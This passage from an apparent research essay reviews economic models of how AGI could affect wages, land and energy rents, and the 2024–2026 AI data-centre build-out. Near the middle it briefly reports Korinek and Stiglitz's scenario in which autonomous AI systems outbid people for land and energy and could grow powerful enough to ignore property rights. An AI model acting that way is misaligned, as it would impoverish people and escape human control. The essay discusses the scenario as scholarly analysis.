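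This is consistent with the theory of trade. As Restrepo points out, Ricardo's example with two countries and two goods requires only one of the countries to specialise. A country much larger than its trading partner makes both goods, and its costs set the price of each. Computers are the large country, and two winemakers can't make all the wine it uses. The workers still benefit from trade. Their wage is 1, twice what they earned without computers, because each winemaker saves 40 units of compute and a unit now adds 0.025.

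None of this shows that a worker could live on the wage. Korinek and Juelfs explain that economists using trade theory take each country's workers as given and work out how best to use them, even if they earn a pittance. The theory doesn't cover whether the work is worth the cost of keeping the workers alive. The essay from Epoch AI adds that anyone can find a job by accepting a low enough wage, so the existence of jobs is no reassurance. According to a LessWrong post, *on comparative advantage and agi*, about a billion people in Africa already can't afford a healthy diet, although they have a comparative advantage in something.

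### The no-AGI zone

Comparative advantage sets no lower limit on wages, but Restrepo derives one from a thought experiment. In it, a small, representative group of workers moves to a zone without AI and works as people did before AI existed.

1. With constant returns to scale, the group produces as much per person as the whole economy used to, which was the old average wage.
2. The rest of the economy loses what the group was adding, which is the present average wage.
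3. Competitive markets already arrange production so that output is as large as possible, so the move can't raise total output.
4. The present average wage must therefore be at least as high as the old one.

In the version where wine takes 40 units of compute, a worker who moved to the zone would produce 0.5 there, and the economy outside would lose 1. When bread and wine both take 10 units, the worker would still produce 0.5, but the economy outside would lose only 0.5, so the wage is exactly at its lower limit.

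The proof shows that the average wage does not fall, but an individual's wage still can. Suppose that one of the two workers can only bake and the other can only make wine, which takes 40 units of compute. Each earned 0.5 before. Once there is enough compute for computers to do both tasks, the winemaker earns 1 and the baker 0.25. Total wages have risen from 1 to 1.25, but the baker's pay has halved.

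The comparison is also with an economy that has no computers. Workers today have spent decades with computers that do some tasks, and the table shows how far their wages could fall from that starting point. With 980 units of compute, the wage is 3.5 while only people can make wine and 0.5 once computers can make it too. Workers lose six-sevenths of their pay, yet the theorem holds because they earn no less than they did before computers. Thompson and colleagues are therefore much less certain than Restrepo that workers would benefit. They cite a finding by David Autor and Neil Thompson that wages have fallen in the past when automation took over the tasks that needed the most expertise.

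Economists also disagree about how low the wage would be once machines can do everything. Korinek and Suh calculated that it would settle at a low level. Trammell objects that their method holds one parameter of the production function fixed when it could equally well hold a different one fixed, which would give a completely different wage. He reports that he confirmed this with Korinek. We therefore can't tell from theory alone whether full automation would raise or lower wages from today's level, even if labour and capital are the only scarce inputs.

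### When the zone needs land

People who moved to a no-AGI zone would need land to live on and grow food. Suppose that output is the square root of the product of the number of workers and the amount of land, and that there are two workers and two units of land. Machines then arrive that can do the work of six more people.

| | Before the machines | After |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 2 | 4 |
| Wage of each worker | 0.5 | 0.25 |
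| Total rent | 1 | 2 |
| Income of machine owners | 0 | 1.5 |
| Wages and rent together | 2 | 2.5 |

A worker who went back to the old way of life would need one unit of land and produce one unit of output with it. But machine production has doubled the rent on that land from 0.5 to 1, so the worker would have nothing left after paying it. The wage can now fall below its old level because the zone has to compete with machine production for land.

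Restrepo acknowledges this and answers it in a footnote. A group that left and took its share of the land with it would produce 1 per person, while the economy outside would lose 0.25 in wages and 1 in rent. By the same reasoning as before, wages and rent together can't fall. He adds that AGI can't make people collectively worse off, because "we own these other factors just as we own labor". This is true of the population as a whole, but it doesn't help someone who owns no land.

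He also expects AI to expand the supply of land and energy. Benzell is less sure that the zone would get the resources it needs. In the podcast he compares Restrepo's argument to the old idea that anyone can go into the forest and cut some wood, but says a powerful AI might take the wood first. Smith agrees that this is the main danger and gives the example of horses. They could still pull things well when motor vehicles arrived, but the city land they used and the time of the people who looked after them had more profitable uses.

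Thompson and colleagues mention rare-earth minerals as another input that could limit growth whatever AI can do. Trammell thinks constant returns are a reasonable approximation for now, because only a small share of output pays for natural resources. But he limits this claim to economies not too different from today's, and an economy with hundreds of times more compute would be very different.

Wages could fall without any shortage of land if workers lose the tools they use. Trammell describes an economy in which some capital produces output on its own, as a robot factory would, and the rest helps people work. Owners move their capital to whichever use pays more, so the return on tools has to match the return on robots. If workers and tools contribute equally to output, each doubling of the return on robots leaves workers with a quarter of the tools and half the wage, however much capital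 there is in total. Wages rise instead if the technology that helps workers improves as fast as the robots.

A forum comment, *Automation only decreases wages if the economy becomes “decreasing returns to scale”*, points out that workers in Trammell's example would be far better off if they cut themselves off from the rest of the economy, because their wages fall only when capital leaves. This is consistent with Restrepo's proof, because people in his pre-AGI economy work without tools, so investors have no capital to withdraw. Real workers use tools, so the proof gives less assurance about their wages than it seems to.

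### Whether compute or algorithms arrive first

The path to full automation depends on what limits it. In what Restrepo calls a compute-binding transition, the software exists, but firms don't have enough compute to use it everywhere. In an algorithm-binding transition, compute is plentiful, and firms automate each task as soon as the software works.

The bread-and-wine economy shows the difference, again with 40 units of compute needed to match a winemaker. If computers can do both tasks from the start, the wage stays at 0.5 until there are 20 units of compute. It then rises gradually to 1 at 80 units, when using computers to make wine becomes worthwhile, and remains at 1 as compute grows further. If the winemaking software arrives only after compute has grown to 980 units, the wage first climbs to 3.5, then drops immediately to 1.

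Restrepo proves similar results for economies with many tasks and skills. When compute is the limit, total wages rise throughout, although some workers' pay can fall temporarily as they leave a task that computers are taking over. When algorithms are the limit, some workers earn a large premium because only they can do something everyone needs, and they lose it suddenly when software takes over their last such task. Restrepo regards this path as riskier and asks how workers could share the risk. But workers are not necessarily better off when compute is the limit, since the winemakers in the example reach the same wage either way and earn more before the fall when algorithms are the limit.

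Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won’t automate most jobs*, thinks the present looks more like the jagged path, noting that construction workers on data centres earn about $81,800 a year, roughly 32% more than those on other projects. This is weak evidence, because a building boom would raise builders' pay even if AI automated nothing. Thompson and colleagues expect a mixture, with some tasks limited by compute and others by algorithms.

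Smith raises a problem that neither path includes. If computers took over medicine for ten years and then moved to something more valuable, people would need to be doctors again, but by then the medical schools would have closed.

### Whether compute can keep growing

Restrepo takes the growth of compute as given, and Thompson and colleagues object that this hides some very important parts of the transition to AGI. They report that the yearly improvement in microprocessor performance fell from 52% in 1994–2003 to 4% in 2015–18. Graphics chips, which AI uses, have kept improving for longer, but they face the same physical limits. Better algorithms can make up for some of the slowdown. Between 2014 and 2023 they improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have, while more efficient hardware gave a 45-fold gain. Most of the improvement in those models came from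 spending more on hardware, and that spending can't keep rising indefinitely unless the economy grows with it.

They also argued that some abilities might need far more compute than anyone could afford. Their example was ARC-AGI-2, a test of working out unfamiliar rules. In August 2025, the best AI score on it was 16%, while the human average was 62%. AI scores have since risen far above 16%, so the example no longer supports their argument, although other tasks could still turn out to be expensive.

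Their argument about cost has held up better. They cite a study of jobs that computer vision could already do, which estimated that in many cases employing people would stay cheaper for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. If costs fell slowly enough, firms might stop adding compute long before it could replace most workers. People would then keep their jobs because compute was too expensive, and the labour share would never fall to zero.

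## The same economy with fixed land and energy: how wages can fall

Restrepo's proof that workers as a group lose nothing from AI depends on leaving out land and every other input that people can't make more of. Models that include such an input give results ranging from slightly slower growth to wages too low to live on. The results depend mostly on how much income goes to the owners of the fixed input and how closely machines can substitute for people.

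### Wages that follow the price of machines

The economist Robin Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001) models an economy whose inputs are labour, ordinary computers and all other capital. People or sufficiently intelligent machines can supply the labour. The model does not include land, but doubling all three inputs less than doubles output, as would happen if they shared a fixed amount of land. In Hanson's example the exponents on the three inputs add up to 0.77, so we can read the remaining 0.23 as land's share of income.

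While machine workers cost more than they earn, nobody builds them, and wages rise with output per person. Once they earn enough to cover their cost, wages fall as their price falls. Suppose that a machine able to do one person's job costs $100,000, and that computer prices halve every two years, as Hanson assumes. In its first year the machine loses about $29,000 of its value, and its owner also wants perhaps $5,000 in interest, so it has to earn about $34,000. A person competing with it earns the same. Two years later the wage is $17,000, and after ten years it is about $1,100.

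Cheaper computing did not have this effect in Restrepo's bread-and-wine economy, because each unit of compute earned more as software improved. In Hanson's model, diminishing returns prevent the return on investment from rising this way. He assumes a constant interest rate, so investors keep adding machines until each earns only what it costs.

In his example the world economy grows by 4.3% a year before machine workers arrive and by 45% a year afterwards. Output then doubles every 18 months while the wage halves every two years. If customers insist on human workers for some services, and these services keep labour's share of output at 5%, output doubles more slowly, every 27 months, but wages rise with it.

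In *The Economic Implications of Intelligent Machines* (2009), the writer Martin Ford called Hanson's conclusions counterintuitive and doubted that an economy could grow so fast while wages fell below subsistence. Growth in Hanson's model doesn't depend on wages, because even if workers buy very little, owners of capital can buy the output or invest it in more machines. People could even become much richer if they owned a constant fraction of the capital. Bet On It's *What the Future Holds* summarizes this as "Simon for people, Malthus for robots", after the economist Julian Simon, who thought that population growth makes people richer.

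### A resource that nothing can replace

*Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2017) explicitly includes a fixed resource in its model. Once machines can supply the labour, this resource, which nobody can reproduce, eventually limits growth. Real wages then fall, and the owners of the resource receive all the gains.

Workers can lose even if production needs no land, because they also need somewhere to live. Their wages might buy as many factory goods as before, but if rich owners outbid them for homes near the city centre, workers have to move further out and spend more time travelling.

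The outcome is most extreme when land and the other inputs are gross complements. Set today's output and today's combined quantity of labour and machines, X, both equal to 1, and let land receive 5% of income. With an elasticity of 0.5 between land and everything else, output is

Y = 1 / (0.95/X + 0.05).

Output can't exceed 1/0.05, or 20 times today's level, however large X becomes. Land's share of income is 0.05 × Y, so it reaches 50% when output has grown tenfold and approaches 100% as output approaches the ceiling. Near the ceiling, one more machine or worker adds almost nothing to output and therefore earns almost nothing.

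The ceiling on output depends heavily on the elasticity. If the elasticity is 0.2, output can only about double, which would take 25 years at 3% growth. If it is 0.8, output can grow 160,000-fold, which would take about four centuries at the same rate. Both values are compatible with a land share of 5% today.

New technology can also raise the limit that fixed land and energy place on output. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that as land's share of income grows, inventors gain more by finding ways to use less of it. In the long run all technical progress would save land, and output would grow at the same rate as that progress. If each acre could do the work that 1.01 acres did a year earlier, output could grow by 1% a year indefinitely. The argument that output must stop growing therefore holds only if land-saving progress stops too.

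### Fast growth with a small land share

Trammell and Korinek doubt that such a hard limit is near, and their main calculations use the Cobb-Douglas case. Natural resources earn less than 5% of income, and a land share of 5% gives

Y = A · F(K, L)^0.95 · W^0.05.

A is technology, W is the fixed amount of land, and F combines machines and labour. After full automation, machines make up nearly all of F.

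Suppose that people invest a constant fraction of output and that better technology raises output by 1%. The number of machines eventually grows by 1% too, which adds another 0.95% to output. This leads to 0.95% more machines, which add about 0.90%, and so on. The sum 1 + 0.95 + 0.90 + ... is 1/0.05, or 20, so output grows 20 times as fast as technology. Today capital earns about a third of income, so each round adds only a third as much as the one before, and the sum is 1.5. If technology improves by 1% a year, full automation raises growth from 1.5% to 20% a year.

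This result depends heavily on land's share of income. If land received 40% instead of 5%, output would grow only 2.5 times as fast as technology. In either case, growth stops if technology stops improving.

### When wages rise and when they fall

Wages may not rise even if the economy grows 20% a year. If people and machines are perfect substitutes, a person earns what a machine earns for the same work, and investors keep building machines until each yields only the return they require. Technology that raises the productivity of people and machines equally therefore leads to more machines, and the wage stays the same.

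If all progress improves machines alone, it affects wages in two opposite ways. Plentiful machines make the abilities that only people have more valuable, but the machines also crowd the land, so any additional work adds less. Trammell and Korinek compare the two effects using the substitution parameter, ρ = 1 − 1/ε, where ε is the elasticity of substitution between people and machines. It is 0.5 when the elasticity is 2, and 1 when people and machines are perfect substitutes. With a land share of 5%, the wage is proportional to

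F^(0.95 − ρ).

Wages therefore rise only if the non-land share of income is greater than ρ. This requires an elasticity below 20 if the land share is 5%, and below 2.5 if it is 40%. The critical elasticity is one divided by the land share, which is also the factor by which full automation multiplies technical progress.

The table gives the wage after F has grown a thousandfold, as a multiple of the original wage.

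| Elasticity between people and machines | Land share 5% | Land share 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.13 |
| 20 | 1.0 | 0.09 |
| Perfect substitutes | 0.71 | 0.06 |

With a land share of 5%, the fixed factor lowers wages slowly. Even if machines replace people perfectly, a thousandfold increase in F lowers wages by less than a third, and halving them takes a millionfold increase. If machines improve by 1% a year, wages take about 70 years to halve, and output grows about half a millionfold in that time. Wages fall much faster in Hanson's model because he assumes that machine workers get cheaper by 29% a year. With a land share of 40%, wages halve before F has grown sixfold.

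The resource argument is therefore much stronger if land's share of income rises a lot, which the Cobb-Douglas function rules out by holding that share constant. The share would rise if land and machines were gross complements, as in the example with a ceiling on output. We can't tell from today's share alone whether this will happen.

How closely machines will substitute for people is also uncertain. Labour economists usually put the elasticity of substitution between workers with and without a university degree at a little under 2. If AI were no closer a substitute for people than these two groups are for each other, wages would rise even with a land share of 40%. But machines that could do every job would probably be much closer substitutes.

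Scarce skills can have the same effect as fixed land. Machines that replace unskilled workers can permanently lower those workers' wages if better-paid occupations require skills the workers can't acquire.

### Resources that run out

Land is still there after each harvest, but burning oil uses it up. The supply of an exhaustible resource like oil must therefore shrink eventually. Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1974 that output can still grow if technical progress makes up for the shrinking supply.

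If firms use 1% of the remaining oil each year, the amount they use also falls by 1% a year. If oil earns 5% of income, this directly lowers output by about 0.05% a year. With a constant workforce, output then grows if technical progress is faster than 0.05% a year. Automation doesn't change this threshold, but it makes growth much faster above it and decline much faster below it. In the table, capital earns a third of income before automation and 95% afterwards, people invest a constant share of output, and machines wear out.

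| Technical progress per year | Growth before full automation | Growth after full automation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.08% | −1% |
| 0.05% | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 1.4% | 19% |

Before automation, a constant workforce slows the decline in output. After automation, lower output means fewer new machines, which lowers output further, until output is falling as fast as the supply of oil. So the end of technical progress would do more damage to an automated economy that depended on exhaustible resources than to one that depended only on land.

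Automation can also change how fast resources are extracted. The owner of an oil field can sell now and invest the money, or wait for a higher price. Waiting becomes more attractive if automation and rapid progress make demand grow quickly, while slow growth and a high return on machines favour selling now. In models that combine Stiglitz's assumptions with machines that replace workers perfectly, automation can therefore slow extraction and raise growth when progress is strong and people save enough. With too little progress, it can speed up extraction and lower growth.

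An economy that ran on sunlight instead of exhaustible fuels would be in the same position as one with fixed land, because sunlight arrives at a steady rate however much of it people use. Metals fall between fuels and land, since people can recycle them but lose some each time.

### Wages below subsistence

Matthew Barnett, who wrote the essay for Epoch AI, thinks wages will probably end up too low to live on. He starts from the idea that an exact copy of the Earth would produce as much as the original, but people can copy workers and equipment but not land.

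Barnett thinks it plausible that, for many years after AGI, inventions by AI workers will raise wages more than crowding lowers them. In his account, wages fall later, when technology approaches its physical limits while the number of AI workers keeps growing. He therefore puts the chance that wages drop below subsistence at one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100.

In Malthus's account, deaths stop wages from falling below a certain level. Without that limit, wages could fall as low as the cost of running an AI worker. Barnett expects this to be lower than the cost of sustaining a person, even if the hardware uses energy no more efficiently than the human body, because an AI doesn't get tired or lose concentration.

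Barnett relies more than he needs to on technical progress ending. Trammell and Korinek's results imply that wages can stagnate while technology is still improving, because each improvement makes it worthwhile to build more machines. Wages can even fall if the improvements are mainly to machines. Whether wages stay above subsistence depends mostly on the cost of a machine that does a person's job. If such a machine costs its owner $3,000 a year in interest and wear and $500 in energy, competition pushes the wage towards $3,500, which is above subsistence in a poor country but far below it in a rich one.

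If progress ended, however, the wage would come close to this cost everywhere, because investors would have time to build every profitable machine. Barnett's long-run conclusion is therefore plausible if machines are close substitutes for people and cheaper to maintain. His odds for the next 20 years have much less support. Technology is unlikely to reach its physical limits that soon, so a wage collapse by then would have to come from machines multiplying faster than other equipment, or from progress that made machines more productive but not people.

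Trammell thinks theory alone can't settle the question, and sorts the cases by what happens to output when labour and capital both double, and by how closely machines can replace people. The table assumes that all workers are alike, that there is only one kind of capital, and that machines become very plentiful while labour-augmenting technology stays the same.

| If labour and capital double | Machines replace people imperfectly | Machines replace people perfectly |
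|---|---|---|
| Output less than doubles | Wages may rise or fall | Wages fall |
| Output doubles | Wages rise | Wages may rise or fall |
| Output more than doubles | Wages rise | Wages rise |

Of the six combinations, only crowding with perfect substitution reliably lowers wages. Output might more than double if a larger economy allowed more specialisation, though Trammell considers both this effect and the present crowding from natural resources weak.

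Barnett commented that he had described almost exactly these conditions, and that he found them fairly plausible. The two therefore disagree less about the theory than about how likely the conditions are. Trammell suggested that he might be the more pessimistic about wages, because owners could move capital from tools that help workers to robots that don't need them.

Trammell and Korinek count robots as capital, and in their model wages still depend on how closely the robots replace people and how much land production needs. So another common reply, that AI is a kind of capital and more capital has raised wages throughout the industrial era, doesn't settle whether AI will raise wages.

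Barnett's forecast is about wages only. He expects that people could still live well on dividends, government payments or charity.

### The example of horses

American horses show what can happen to workers whose work is worth less than their upkeep. For a long time, new technology seemed to do them no harm. In a passage from *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (2015), reproduced in Fabius Maximus' *Lessons for us about AI from the horse apocalypse* (2017), Brynjolfsson and McAfee report that the number of horses and mules grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million. Railways replaced stagecoaches, but growing cities and farms needed more horses for other work.

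Petrol engines could do that work too. The economic historians Alan Olmstead and Paul Rhode estimate in *Reshaping the Landscape* that the number of horses and mules on farms peaked at 26.7 million in 1918. By 1960 there were fewer than 3 million, and farmers had more than 4.5 million tractors. The change took about four decades, partly because early tractors could plow but couldn't cultivate between rows of growing crops. In 1940 most farms with a tractor still kept horses or mules.

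A farm horse ate the crops from about three acres a year. In 1915, feeding horses and mules, including those in cities and mines, took about 93 million acres of cropland, roughly a quarter of harvested American cropland. By 1960 it took 5 million acres. Farmers used the freed cropland to grow food and fibre for people, and most of the horses' pasture went to dairy cows and beef cattle. The additional supply almost certainly lowered crop prices.

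This part of the example counts against the resource argument, because tractors relieved the shortage of land. They ran on oil, so they did not compete with horses for fields. Horses disappeared because an additional horse "was not worth its feed and care", according to Equitable Growth's *Technological Progress Anxiety* (2015). AI would be different if data centres and robots needed much of the land and energy that people use.

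Decades earlier, in *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment*, the economist Wassily Leontief (1983) expected the role of human labour to decrease as the role of horses did when tractors gradually replaced them all. In *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (Leontief, 1979), he used the same comparison to explain why output per worker, a common measure of productivity, can mislead. If the harvest stays at 100 while the number of horses falls from 20 to 2, the harvest per horse rises from 5 to 50, although farmers have less and less use for horses. Output per worker can rise in the same way while the value of an additional worker falls.

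But Leontief also gave the standard reply that "human beings are not horses; they can reason", and in a democracy they can vote. He proposed shorter working hours and policies to keep family incomes rising. Brynjolfsson and McAfee, quoted in DeLong's *Must-Read* (2015), add that people, unlike horses, can own capital. A person who owned shares in the machines could live well even if no employer would pay for their work. They concede that ownership of capital has always been very unequal and has recently become more so.

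Horses did not disappear. American farms had more of them in 1999 than in 1960, mostly for recreation, and Trammell and Korinek note that total spending on horses has not approached zero. This supports the view that people will keep paying for some human work because they prefer it, though that would do little for workers whose work nobody prefers.

Property protects people only as long as they keep it. Korinek and Stiglitz consider a future in which AI systems act for themselves and buy resources. At first these systems would mostly buy things that people hardly use, such as silicon, and people would gain from trading with them. Later they could bid up the price of land and energy until people could no longer afford to raise children, and the population would shrink without anyone starving. Korinek and Stiglitz suggest preventing people from selling their share of the scarce resources to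 AI systems, or paying them an income that rises with the prices of those resources. They acknowledge that neither measure would work if AI systems became powerful enough to ignore property rights.

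## The AI building boom of 2024 to 2026: what is scarce now

Companies building AI data centres are already short of several inputs, so the boom tests the resource argument in an economy that still needs workers. Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, a collection of estimates based on satellite images and permits, puts American investment in data centres, computing hardware and networks at 1.4% of output in early 2026, up from 0.7%. Epoch AI also estimates that worldwide spending on AI infrastructure is approaching $1 trillion a year. If natural resources are already the limit, much of this money should be going to the owners of land, fuel and minerals.

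### The inputs to a data centre

Chips are the most expensive input. In 2024 Korinek was certain that the computing power of a leading Nvidia chip would be much cheaper within a few years. In June 2026, Patel noted that the H100, an Nvidia AI chip released in 2022, cost more to rent than it had three years earlier, although the world had far more chips and better ones. He attributes the increase to smarter AI models, which make each hour of computing worth more. Old chips can only hold their value like this if buyers can't get enough new ones. Much of the income from the shortage goes to Nvidia, which designs the chips. In the quarter it reported in November 2026, it earned a profit of $65.3 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026).

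AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which is fast memory stacked close to the processor. Three companies make nearly all of it, and one of them, SK Hynix, had sold its whole 2026 output of memory chips by October 2025. A new memory factory takes two or three years to build and equip.

Electricity is short mainly because the equipment to generate and deliver it is short. PJM, which runs the grid in 13 American states, pays power stations to be available when it needs them. The price it pays rose from $29 per megawatt per day for 2024–25 to $333 for 2027–28, the most its auction rules allowed. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that a typical power project completed in 2023 had requested a grid connection nearly five years earlier. By the end of 2025 GE Vernova, a leading maker of gas turbines, had enough orders and reservations to keep its factories busy into 2029. Some builders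 avoid the wait for a grid connection by generating their own power, as Elon Musk's company xAI did when it brought mobile gas turbines to its first site in Memphis.

Skilled builders are also scarce, which helps to explain why they earn more on data centres than on other projects. An American electrician's apprenticeship takes four or five years. The AI boom has raised the pay of some manual workers. According to the argument, their pay would fall in an economy that no longer needed them, but robots can do very little of this work so far.

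A lack of finance had not stopped construction by the summer of 2026, and an August case study of Anthropic in Epoch AI's collection concluded that finance was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. But Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle were on course to spend more on buildings and equipment than their businesses brought in, so they would need to borrow or use savings. In November, worries about financing and the return on AI spending contributed to the worst day for technology shares in a year, according to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026). If investors did hold back, it would be because they expected additional computing capacity to earn too little, which would suggest that the shortage of such capital was ending.

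None of these shortages has stopped growth. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, while the record for power has doubled every ten months. These rates imply that computing capacity per watt at the largest sites doubles about every two years.

### Much energy and few chips

Inner Mongolia, in northern China, has abundant energy, and Huawei has built one of the country's largest AI data centres there, called Horinger. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated its computing capacity from satellite images of its cooling equipment and from figures on Huawei's chip sales. Their unit is the H100-equivalent, the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. The table compares Horinger with SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the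 world. The power figures are from two Epoch AI pages, *Huawei Horinger* for Horinger and *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* for Colossus 2.

| | Horinger | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Power for computing | 170 MW | about 946 MW |
| Computing capacity (H100-equivalents) | 81,000 | about 1.1 million |
| Power per H100-equivalent | 2.1 kW | 0.8 kW |

Horinger has 18% of the power of Colossus 2 but only 7% of its computing capacity, because Huawei's chips do less computing per watt. The estimate of Horinger's computing capacity is rough. It could be anywhere from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, but even the top of that range is only an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity.

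More electricity alone would not close the gap. Horinger would need about 630,000 of its present chips to use as much power as Colossus 2, and Huawei had sold only about 1.5 million of the two models by the end of March 2026. American export controls restrict what China's chip industry can buy, and Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia. Memory is now the main obstacle. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, though Chinese factories should narrow that to 11 times by 2028. Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that Huawei has stopped its plan to sell AI chips abroad because it can't meet demand in China. DeepSeek alone reportedly wants 160,000 Huawei chips,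 more than Horinger now has, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026).

Horinger's costs suggest why companies build where they can get chips and connections and worry less about the price of power. The site cost about $6.4 billion, or nearly $1.3 billion a year if it lasts five years. Running it at 170 megawatts all year would take about 1.5 million megawatt-hours, which would cost roughly $104 million at an assumed price of $70 each. Electricity would then make up about 8% of the total, so doubling its price would raise the cost of computing by about 8%. Only part of an electricity bill pays for fuel, so the owners of natural resources receive an even smaller share.

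### Where governments and voters decide

The Gulf states have cheap energy, money and desert land. Energy attracted builders to Abu Dhabi, where the Emirati company G42 announced a data-centre campus in May 2025 that is meant to reach five gigawatts, several times the power of Colossus 2. OpenAI was to use the first part. But the American government set the pace, because the chips come from American companies and need export licences. In November 2025 the government allowed G42 and the Saudi company Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips, enough for only a small fraction of such a campus.

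Local permission matters as well. Satellite images show that villages in Horinger were cleared to make room for data centres. American residents have more say. On 3 November 2026 voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centres and sided against the industry in nearly all of them, according to the CNBC count used in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reported that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents worried about electricity bills, water and air pollution.

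These votes are partly about natural resources. A household that expects a data centre to raise its electricity bill is objecting to the competition for energy that the resource argument predicts. A shortage can therefore lead to a ban before it leads to a high price. The ban changes who gains from the shortage, because a landowner whose site already has permission and a grid connection can charge more, as the owners of the best land did in Ricardo's example. The voters who made such sites scarce get none of that extra money unless their town also taxes the site.

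### Which shortages can end

| What is short | Kind of limit | What would end the shortage | Likely time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and memory | Capital | New factories | 2 to 4 years |
| Turbines, transformers and power lines | Capital | New factories and lines | 3 to 10 years |
| Electricians and other builders | Labour | Training, or robots that can do the work | 4 to 5 years for training |
| Export licences and local approval | Political permission | A change of policy | No fixed limit |
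| Fuel, sunlight and land | Natural resources | Not yet a general limit | Not applicable |

The times are rough guesses based on how long such projects have taken, and demand may grow faster than the new supply. They would also be longer if political permission for power lines and chip factories were hard to get. Even so, given time, people can make more of most of the things that hold up construction in 2026. Export controls could last for decades, but only if a government chose to keep them.

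In the boom, owners of scarce things collect large incomes, as the argument claims, but those things are chip designs and factories rather than natural resources. The boom therefore supports the argument less than one might expect from the headlines about power shortages. It is still unclear whether natural resources will become the limit once chip designs and factories are no longer scarce.

### The long-run share of natural resources

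If natural resources had been getting scarcer relative to everything else, and little could replace them, their owners should have received a growing share of income. Eden and Kuruc (2024), in *The long-run relationship between per capita incomes and population size*, measured that share since 1970. They found that payments for fuels, minerals, timber, cropland and pasture made up less than 5% of global income, with no trend. Fossil fuels account for most of the ups and downs, and without them the share is lower and just as flat. American data alone show no upward trend either.

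World population doubled over this period, and output grew about fivefold. In the earlier example, where the elasticity of substitution between land and other inputs was 0.5, land's share rose in step with output, so a share of 5% in 1970 would have reached 25% by now. The difference between that and the actual figure is strong evidence against the simplest version of the argument, in which resources are fixed, hard to replace, and used no more efficiently over time.

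The share may have stayed flat because resources are easier to replace than in the example, because people learned to use less of them, or because mines and farms supplied more. The supply of oil and farm products grew a great deal, but that growth could not continue forever. The figures also leave out urban land, so they would not show a rise in rents like the one that made land half of Japan's capital in 1978.

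Eden and Kuruc use the flat share to predict that a larger population would be richer, because the extra ideas would outweigh the extra crowding. They assume that population will stay close to its historical range. That is reasonable for people, whose number they expect to peak this century, but machines could multiply the supply of labour a thousandfold, far beyond anything in the data. The flat share therefore shows that economies have coped with a doubling of population, but it is little guide to a much larger change.

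### How economies saved energy after 1973

The oil shock of 1973 shows how an economy responds when a resource suddenly becomes expensive. Within a few months, the price of oil rose from about $3 a barrel to about $12. Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson (2021), in *Directed Technical Change as a Response to Natural Resource Scarcity*, used postwar American data to estimate how firms reacted. In the short run, firms could hardly replace energy with machines or workers (the elasticity of substitution was close to zero), because a factory needs a certain amount of energy to run the machines it has.

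Over the following years, inventors found ways to use less energy. Hassler and his co-authors estimate that energy-saving technology began to improve rapidly just when the shocks hit, and that progress in saving labour and capital slowed at around the same time. Research had shifted towards saving the input that had become expensive, so energy was much easier to replace over decades than over a year or two. Korinek and Stiglitz expect a similar shift if land's share of income rises.

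In a hypothetical economy that spends 4% of its income on energy, a tripling of the energy price raises the bill to about 12% of income if nobody can use less. If the energy needed per unit of output then falls 2% a year, the bill drops to 6% after about 35 years and returns to 4% after about 55. A temporary shortage could therefore give the owners of energy a very large income for most of a working life.

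American energy use was only about a quarter higher in 2023 than in 1973, although output had more than tripled. Part of the saving came from importing goods that other countries used energy to make, which does not save energy worldwide. But most of it came from more efficient cars, power stations, buildings and factories, and from the growth of services.

Data centres now face the same difference between the short run and the long run. In the short run, an existing chip can't run on half the power, so a missing grid connection can leave a finished data centre idle even though electricity is a small part of the centre's cost. In the long run, newer chips need much less power for the same work.

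### How far away the energy limit is

AI computing uses tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York state, according to Epoch AI. That is roughly 1% of the world's electricity. If AI's electricity use doubled every year, it would equal all the electricity generated today in less than seven years, so either its growth must slow or the electricity supply must expand greatly.

There is plenty of room for the supply to expand. The 5,000-fold gap between sunlight and energy use that Trammell and Korinek cite overstates what is practical, because solar panels capture about a fifth of the light and need space. Panels over a tenth of the Earth's surface, an area equal to about a third of all land, would supply roughly 100 times as much energy as people now use. How long that would last depends on the speed of growth, if energy use grew in step with output:

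| Growth of energy use | Years until use is 100 times today's |
|---|---|
| 2% a year | about 230 |
| 20% a year | about 25 |
| Doubling every year | about 7 |

At ordinary growth rates the limit is too far away to matter for policy now, but full automation could bring it much closer. In an interview for Forethought, a research organisation, the physicist Damon Binder estimated that an economy with free labour could double roughly every year. He used input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. He doesn't consider raw materials a hard barrier. But if energy use kept pace with output and efficiency did not improve, an economy growing that fast would reach the solar limit in the table within a decade. The evidence from the past half century is therefore reassuring only if growth stays near its present speed.

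### Better algorithms

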